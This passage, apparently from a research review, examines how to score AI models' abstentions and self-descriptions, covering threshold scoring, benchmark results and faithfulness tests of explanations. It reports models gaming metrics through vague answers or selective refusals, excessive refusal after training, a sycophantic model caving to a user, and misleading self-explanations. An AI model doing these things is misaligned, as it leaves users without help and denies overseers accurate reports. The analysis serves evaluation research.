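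Some newer tests let models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs a version of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with that option. The original exam was among the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. The evaluator picks a threshold *t* and states the scoring in the prompt: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

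*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 in its examples, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. In the example of 100 questions, answering everything now scores −96, answering only the 40 scores 24 and answering nothing scores 0.

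The same model should act differently under different thresholds. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 points at *t* = 0.5 but −1 point at *t* = 0.9, where each error loses 9 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold, as some human exams state their penalties for wrong answers. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one ranks first can depend on a number that the models were not given. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a special test for made-up answers has little influence if every major leaderboard still rewards guessing.

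### Risk-coverage curves

A model's score at one threshold is a poor guide to its score at another. A *risk-coverage curve* shows performance across all thresholds. The evaluator ranks the model's answers from most to least confident, keeps the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plots the error rate among the answers kept (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

We assume the model from the table above can tell its 40 good answers from its 60 guesses. We compare it with a second model that is right 60% of the time on every question and can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

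| Share of questions answered | Error rate, first model | Error rate, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 70% | 38% | 40% |
| 100% | 49% | 40% |

The second model gets more questions right when both models answer everything, so it is the better choice for someone who needs every question answered. The first makes fewer errors at any coverage below about 74%. With a threshold of 0.75, the first model would answer 40% of the questions and the second would answer none.

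The curve also shows how often a model declines to answer. A model that answers only the two questions out of 100 it is most confident about may get both right, but it is plotted at 2% coverage. Two answers are too few for a reliable error rate, so the left end of any such curve is noisy.

### Results from a benchmark that penalises errors

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. They prompted each model to answer only if it was confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the threshold rule with *t* = 0.5.

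Only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, about half of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right, answered wrongly less often and came first with a score of 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found no model close to exploiting it, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

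Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated question set from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. The difference implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 9%. So even the leading model, when it doesn't answer correctly, gives a wrong answer more often than it declines or partly answers.

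A separate ranking shows the "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. This ranking measures caution rather than knowledge, because a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%.

The formula matters even among scores that penalise errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index gives up to 10 points for accuracy and, separately, up to 5 for a low hallucination rate, instead of using the net score. A model that never answered would get all 5 points for its hallucination rate.

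The split can penalise a right answer. Suppose a model gets 79% of questions right and 12% wrong, as the figures for Fable imply, and then correctly answers another 1% that it used to decline. It gains 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), so it loses 0.14 points. Under the threshold rule, turning a refusal into a right answer always adds a point.

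### Training a model to abstain

The obvious way to train a model to abstain when justified is to use the threshold rule as the reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on maths problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The prompt for each problem stated a randomly drawn threshold. The model learned to refuse more often, but the stated threshold had little effect on its refusals. It refused too much even at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

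They had more success when the model always answered and stated a confidence *q*, and a fixed rule outside the model withheld any answer with *q* below *t*. To get a single reward, they averaged over all thresholds. They first rescaled the rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. A stated confidence of *q* means answering at every threshold up to *q* and abstaining above it. With all thresholds equally likely, the average reward is

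- 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if it is wrong.

This is the same reward as RLCR's, so a model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. The averaging also explains RLCR's purpose, which is to prepare a model for users whose tolerance for error nobody knows in advance.

Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the rule could withhold answers. On a hard set of maths problems, the logarithm of that ratio rose by 0.806 for their small model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio was multiplied by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each model is compared with its own starting point, so the small model didn't necessarily solve more problems than GPT-5. On factual questions, which it wasn't trained on, the small model's calibration error was close to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although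 it answered far fewer of them correctly.

A model can also answer and flag its doubt. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Flagging pays when

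3.5*p* > 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*),

which means when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that carried a flag rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. A model that flagged everything would reach 100% on that second measure, so it needs to be read together with how often right answers carry the flag.

### Refusals in self-descriptions

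Leaving refusals out of the average rewards a model for answering only the questions it does well on. The model with 100 questions would score 90% by answering only its best 40, against 51% if it answered them all. It might also refuse questions about the behaviours users most need to know about, such as leaking secrets. Reporting coverage for each topic next to the score would reveal these selective refusals. Dropping cases in which a reader can't make a prediction, which the next section discusses, carries a similar risk.

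Counting a refusal as an error is unfair when the model has no access to the fact. For example, a model that keeps no record of past conversations can't accurately report how many users objected to its answers last week. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong number, inventing a number can't lower its score. Models may lack access to many such facts, given how poorly their direct self-reports did in *Strangers to Themselves*.

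The threshold rule gives a refusal 0 whether or not the model has access, so a model without access loses nothing by refusing, while a model with access gives up points it could have earned. That incentive may be too weak for behaviours a model has some other reason to conceal, so an evaluator also needs a way to tell whether refusals were justified. One possible test is based on Wu and colleagues' criteria. The share of right answers should be above *t* for the questions a model chooses to answer, and below *t* for the questions it refuses but is then made to answer. If a model declines to say whether it gives way on ethics but describes its behaviour correctly 90% of the time when pressed, the refusal was not justified at a threshold of 0.75. A low score when pressed is harder to interpret, because the model may be misreporting something it could have described.

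Because a model controls its behaviour, it can also pass the threshold without learning anything. If it gives way on 60% of history questions and the threshold *t* is 0.75, its best option is to abstain, which scores 0. But it would score 1 if it started giving way every time and said so.

The rule also leaves open how to score a vague answer that is technically right. The table shows scores for the running example at *t* = 0.75, with a judge checking one case at a time. A statement that permits either outcome counts as right in one column and as no answer in the other.

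| Self-description | Vague counts as right | Vague counts as no answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I never give way" | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "I give way on ethics and not on maths" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "I don't give way on maths; on ethics I may" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "I sometimes give way" | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know whether I give way" | 0 | 0 |

If vague statements count as right, they score higher than both the useful rule and the honest refusal, and the penalty for errors increases the incentive to be vague. A model that would have guessed under right-or-wrong marking can avoid the risk of a penalty by giving a vague answer.

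Counting vague self-descriptions as no answer restores the right order. AA-Omniscience treats accurate but overly coarse answers similarly. For example, the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place is 24.8 in one of its questions. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct and scores 0, the same as declining. For self-descriptions, this amounts to the previous section's flat bonus for committing, since a bonus of *w* sets the threshold at 1 − *w*.

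The threshold rule also discards information. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, because it ignores degrees of error and of doubt. Even an answer as specific as "I give way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions" would score 0, the same as "sometimes". An evaluator can avoid this by scoring stated percentages with a proper scoring rule and keeping the threshold rule for plain claims. Phrases such as "I usually hold firm on maths" are more than plain claims but less than percentages, so the judge has to decide whether one reversal makes them wrong.

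## Does a self-description help a reader predict the model?

An evaluator can score a self-description without deciding how many exceptions "usually" allows. Someone reads the description and predicts what the model will do, and the evaluator checks those predictions against the model's behavior. "I sometimes give way" should score badly on this test because it doesn't tell the reader when the model will give way.

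This approach measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related inputs. Researchers have mostly applied it to explanations of single answers, but it would work for any self-description.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

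To turn this into a score, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation. A reader saw the original question, the answer and the explanation. For each related question, the reader either predicted the model's answer or said that the explanation did not settle it. Using only the settled questions,

precision = number of correct predictions ÷ number of settled questions

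generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of settled questions.

One of their measures of similarity is the share of words that two questions have in common.

Readers were allowed to use ordinary knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. For example, from "omnivores can use chopsticks" and the fact that pigs are omnivores, a reader can infer the model's answer to whether pigs can use chopsticks. The explanation "omnivores can eat meat" isn't enough to infer this. Even with this rule, readers often disagreed about what an explanation implied.

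On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01 to 0.02). Training a model on human approval may therefore do little to make its explanations more predictive.

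### Why saying less can raise precision

Precision is calculated only over the questions that the reader could answer from the explanation. Suppose there are ten related questions. With one explanation, the reader can answer only two and gets both right, so its precision is 100%. With another, the reader can answer all ten and gets eight right, so its precision is 80%. The first explanation ranks higher, although the second gives the reader six more correct predictions.

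A description that yields no definite predictions, such as "I sometimes give way", has undefined precision because the formula divides zero by zero. If the evaluator leaves such descriptions out of the average, a model can raise its score by being vague whenever it might be wrong, just as it could by refusing.

The gap can be large in practice. The language models wrote their yes-or-no questions to fit each explanation, but readers could use the explanations to answer only 59% of them. The precision figures exclude the other 41%.

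Generality partly fixes this by lowering the score of an explanation that determines the answers only to near-copies of one question. Ignoring "can", the questions "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. Ten questions of that form have a generality of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

But generality measures how varied the settled questions are, not how many there are. Two questions with no words in common have a generality of 1, so the explanation that settles two questions out of ten could score higher on both measures. Generality also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. "All birds can fly" is very general but wrong about penguins. Chen and colleagues found that the two measures were essentially uncorrelated.

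Evaluators could report coverage, the share of questions an explanation settles, alongside precision, as a risk-coverage curve does for answers. The two explanations would then have 100% precision at 20% coverage and 80% precision at full coverage. Reporting both is less misleading than reporting precision alone, but it doesn't show how many of the answers the reader could have predicted without any explanation.

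### Subtracting what the reader could already predict

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the reader predict every case twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Both times, the reader knows how the model answered the original question. The improvement in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. Dividing it by the largest improvement possible gives

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

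A score of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it misled the reader.

Suppose the reader is right 60% of the time without an explanation. With the explanation that settles two cases, the reader gets both right and still has a 60% chance on each of the other eight. Expected accuracy is (2 + 8 × 0.6)/10 = 68%, so the normalised gain is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. The explanation that settles all ten raises accuracy to 80%, a normalised gain of 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so the more useful explanation now ranks first.

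The table shows both measures for the running example, in which the model gives way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions. We assume that the reader predicts correctly half the time without a description, and makes a best guess when the description doesn't imply a prediction.

| Self-description | Cases settled | Precision | Reader's accuracy | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
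| "I never give way" | all | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "I give way on ethics and not on maths" | all | 90% | 90% | 0.8 |
| "I don't give way on maths; on ethics I may" | half | 90% | 70% | 0.4 |
| "I sometimes give way" | none | undefined | 50% | 0 |
| "I give way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions" | none | undefined | 90% | 0.8 |

Strictly speaking, the percentages in the last row do not imply an answer in any single case. A reader who makes a best guess from them does as well as one who knows the plain rule, but no better, because accuracy depends only on which outcome the reader thinks more likely. For the same reason, a description that moves the reader's estimate from 60% to 90% does not improve the score. Asking the reader for probabilities and scoring them with a proper scoring rule, as Band and colleagues did for factual paragraphs, would give credit for both the percentages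 and the change in estimate.

No description of this model can score above 0.8, because the model departs from its pattern one time in ten. If a model gives way half the time with no pattern, every description of it scores 0, so an honest answer of "I can't say when" scores the same as an evasive one.

### What explanations added for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Each case posed a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as age or salary. Five language models acted as readers.

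Without explanations, the readers correctly predicted between 64% and 75% of the answers, depending on the model. Every model's explanations raised their accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The smallest model had the lowest normalised gain, 0.11, but above a fairly small size, the gain no longer depended on model size. A 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had the highest gain, 0.37, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.28.

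Part of the gain came from correcting the readers' tendency to expect an altered answer when they saw an altered case. When the answer had stayed the same, the three weaker readers wrongly predicted a change 30% to 39% of the time without an explanation and about 15% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation might reduce this error even if it weren't about any particular model.

Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

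| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.043 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 0.027 |

In every model family, readers predicted a model better with its own explanations than with another model's, and the differences are too large to be noise. But another model's explanations still gave 88% to 95% of the improvement, so most of what readers learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

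One case illustrates the specific part. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. When the employee had longer service and more education, the models gave different answers. All five readers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

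In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) also found that one model's explanations help a reader predict other models. Three small open models answered questions about a passage, and a reader predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the reader's accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the reader predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 when the reader predicted the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or the task, not about Llama.

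For the Qwen 3 models in Mayne's tests, the short explanations written for users were more useful than the reasoning behind them, which was about five times as long. Readers of the reasoning had to find a few relevant features in several hundred words.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

After seeing the explanation, all five of Mayne's readers made the wrong prediction in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models listed, and the share was highest for the smallest models. These figures probably overestimate the harm done, since they include cases the readers would have got wrong without the explanations.

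GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation for a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Because the stated principle was specific and easy to apply, everyone who relied on it wrongly predicted that the model would go straight again.

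Randomness in the models' answers explains only a minority of the errors. A reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 0.78, compared with 0.36 from its explanations. For the largest Gemma model, the figures were 0.91 and 0.35. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would describe this randomness, but they never saw one that did.

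### Mentioning everything

A model's self-description can also be hard to fault because it lists too many factors. "Whether I give way depends on the subject, the wording, the user's tone, their expertise and the length of the conversation" sounds more specific than "sometimes". If researchers then find that tone matters, the description already mentions it. But a reader still can't tell which of the five factors matter, or in which direction.

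Such lists score well on tests that check only for omissions. In the word-insertion test from the first section, an explanation that repeats the whole question always passes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, proved that a model can get a perfect score on that test even if what it mentions is statistically unrelated to what influenced it.

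Counting false alarms keeps an explanation from scoring well just by repeating the question. The evaluator measures how often an explanation mentions inserted words that changed the answer and how often it mentions inserted words that did not. An explanation that repeats the question mentions 100% of both, so it does not distinguish between them.

Correlating mentions with influence combines the two rates, but the result depends heavily on how many of the inserted words were influential. A model might write short explanations when asked to be concise and long ones when asked to be thorough.

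| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation if half the words are influential | Correlation if 1.4% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Long | 80% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The same long explanations score better than the shorter ones in one column and worse in the other, because false alarms dominate the result when influential words are rare. The 1.4% figure is realistic, since Siegel and colleagues found it for a large Qwen model on one of their datasets.

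Their alternative is *F-AUROC*. The evaluator asks for explanations at several levels of detail and plots each as a point, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and correct mentions on the vertical axis. Two further points stand for mentioning nothing (0, 0) and mentioning everything (1, 1). The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. For the two styles in the table, the area is

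0.05 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74.

A model gets a score of 1 if it can mention exactly the influential words, and the minimum of 0.5 if it always mentions everything or always mentions nothing. The score doesn't depend on how common influential words are or favour a particular length. Across the instruction-tuned models that Siegel and colleagues tested, larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

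F-AUROC still tests whether an explanation mentions the influential words. It counts "the word 'greyish' made no difference" as mentioning "greyish", and misses synonyms. A list of the influential words could score perfectly without describing their effects. A high score therefore shows that the model can identify what influenced it, but not that a reader could use the explanation to predict the next answer.

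### Training explanations to be predictive

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained a model using a reader's predictions of its answers. In one experiment, the questions had two options and contained planted cues, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A second model, acting as the reader, saw the first model's reasoning and predicted how it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the reader predicted correctly. Training then pushed the first model towards the successful versions and away from the failed ones.

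Hase and Potts scored the result with the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the reader identified and the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly judged uninfluenced. The score is 0 if the reasoning attributes every answer to the cue, because the reader then judges no answer uninfluenced. It is also 0 if the reasoning never mentions the cue and the reader therefore identifies no influenced answers.

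Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that the reader identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

The trained models did not necessarily stop following the cues. One model, asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, reasoned that it was, then noted that the user disagreed. It wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answered no. A reader can predict this sycophantic answer from the explanation.

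A second experiment used more general questions, such as the same question about a different substance, or one that replaced "most" with "least". The reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two results are on different scales, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a cue changes 20% of answers, and the reader goes from identifying 10% of these to identifying 80%, with no false alarms. The geometric mean rises by 58 points, from 0.32 to 0.89, while plain accuracy rises by only 14, from 82% to 96%.

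Even so, the general questions were clearly harder. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning's contribution to the reader's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and to 3.0 on the other. On the other two, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. An earlier section described this incentive to become predictable, and we can detect it by comparing readers who see the reasoning with readers who don't.

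The gains were also narrow. Training on planted cues didn't help with general questions, and training on general questions didn't help with planted cues. The score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect.

When Hase and Potts rewarded the same predictions through reinforcement learning alone, the reasoning grew from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, it stayed at about the original length and worked better on unfamiliar cues (81% against 67%). A reward based on a reader's predictions can therefore lengthen explanations without making them better than shorter ones.

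### Specific explanations that are wrong

Karvonen and colleagues studied odd responses to real user prompts, where nobody had planted the cause. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the yes-or-no questions about prompt edits, and separate versions of both models on written reports that listed the causes of each behaviour and the edits that supported each cause.

Training on yes-or-no questions made the models more accurate on new prompts, on prompts from a source they had not seen, and on planted hints, which the training did not target. They ended up about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer. That is a strong result for the small model, but it also means that a reader as capable as Opus would gain little from asking the model about itself.

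Training on written reports went less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the models' explanations to five readers of different strength, who predicted the effects of edits. The explanations helped none of the readers before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest readers and made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named particular causes and edits but were often wrong. Strong readers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so believing a false explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

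The researchers used planted hints to test what the small model had learned. Users described a dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong, and the researchers then asked the model why it had agreed with them.

| Model | Blamed the user's opinion when it had changed the answer | Blamed it when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
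| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |

The small model went from almost never mentioning the opinion to nearly always mentioning it, so its explanations became more specific, but readers still learned almost nothing from them. The larger model learned to distinguish when the opinion made a difference, though it still wrongly blamed the opinion in almost a third of the cases where it made none.

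The form of the training data may explain part of the difference. A yes-or-no answer is a single word, so the whole training signal depends on getting it right. In a written report, the model can imitate most of the text, including the layout, tone and plausible percentages, without identifying the true cause. If so, training on examples of specific explanations is a risky way to reduce vagueness, because the model could learn to sound specific without becoming more accurate.

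Karvonen and colleagues think their tests may understate what the models learned. When a single phrase had caused the behaviour, trained models named that phrase more often than untrained ones did. They treat this result as preliminary because the same process produced both the training reports and the test.

### Dependence on the reader

The same explanation can help one reader and harm another, so its score depends on who reads it. In Mayne's tests, explanations raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker readers and by about 5 for the two stronger ones. Normalising the gains reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Calculated from the published accuracies, the normalised gains are about 0.34 for the weaker readers and 0.24 for the stronger ones.

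An evaluator who switched to better readers each year might therefore report that explanations were getting worse when they had not changed. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the five readers largely agreed on which models' explanations helped most.

The score also excludes what the reader already knew. As in the comparisons with other models, a true statement that everyone expects, such as "I refuse to help build bombs", scores zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the description is evasive.

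The result also depends on what the reader sees beforehand, for the same reason. Qwen3-0.6B had the least useful explanations of the 18 models when readers already knew its answer to the original question. When the reader without an explanation didn't see that answer, the model had the largest gain in its family. It gave almost the same answer in every case, so readers learned a great deal from seeing one answer, and the gain had little to do with the explanation.

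### Dependence on the cases

Normalised gains varied more between subjects than between models. They averaged 0.43 for predictions about diabetes and 0.06 for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made readers less accurate, and one model's gain was −0.30. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, gains also fell as the second case differed from the first in more features. An explanation that helps readers predict a model's answers in similar cases may therefore be of little use for less similar ones.

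Chen and colleagues say that users and developers should choose the cases they care about. Users and developers should make this choice before seeing the results, as with the pool of comparison models.

Rare behaviour is difficult to score with any choice of cases. If a model leaks a secret in one conversation out of 100, a reader who always predicts "no leak" is already right 99% of the time. A description that lets the reader predict the leak as well, with no other errors, scores 1. If it also leads the reader to predict one leak that doesn't happen, it scores 0, and with two such false alarms it scores −1. An evaluator would need a very large sample, or one chosen to include more leaks, to get a stable result.

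### Why explanations look better than reported rates

These results seem to conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models' predictions of their own rates of behaviour barely correlated with the measured rates. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of errors removed and the other is a correlation, but the contrast is striking enough to need an explanation.

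Part of the gain in prediction disappears once generic information is removed. In Mayne's tests, another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain, and a model's own explanation had an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.04. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models had hardly any advantage in predicting themselves. Both studies suggest that models can provide a fair amount of information about how models behave in general, but little that is specific to themselves.

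The tasks also differ in how far the model has to generalise. An explanation concerns an answer the model has just given, and the reader applies it to a very similar case. A rate covers many situations that the model may never have considered together. The gains decline with distance, which fits this account.

Readers of explanations also contribute their own reasoning. Someone who knows that GPT-5.2 gave weight to the employee's short service can apply that rule to the new case. Blandfort and Pawar's models instead had to convert whatever information they had into a percentage, and they often answered 0% to questions about misconduct.

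That suggests the studies differed in whether an answer could make the model look bad. In most of Mayne and colleagues' cases, neither answer would, while Blandfort and Pawar asked mainly about behaviour that a model would be expected to deny. The low gains on moral dilemmas are consistent with this. But when Mayne and colleagues looked at individual features, they found little sign that models were hiding the influence of race or sex. The features most associated with misleading explanations were ordinary ones such as education and radiation therapy.

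A tendency to give flattering explanations cannot explain why untrained explanations did not help in Karvonen's tests either, since many of the behaviours were innocent mistakes, such as misreading a line of code. Those conversations were long and contained many possible causes of the behaviour, whereas a patient record in Mayne's tests had about ten features, nearly all of them relevant. The favourable results may therefore be due as much to the simple cases as to the quality of the explanations.
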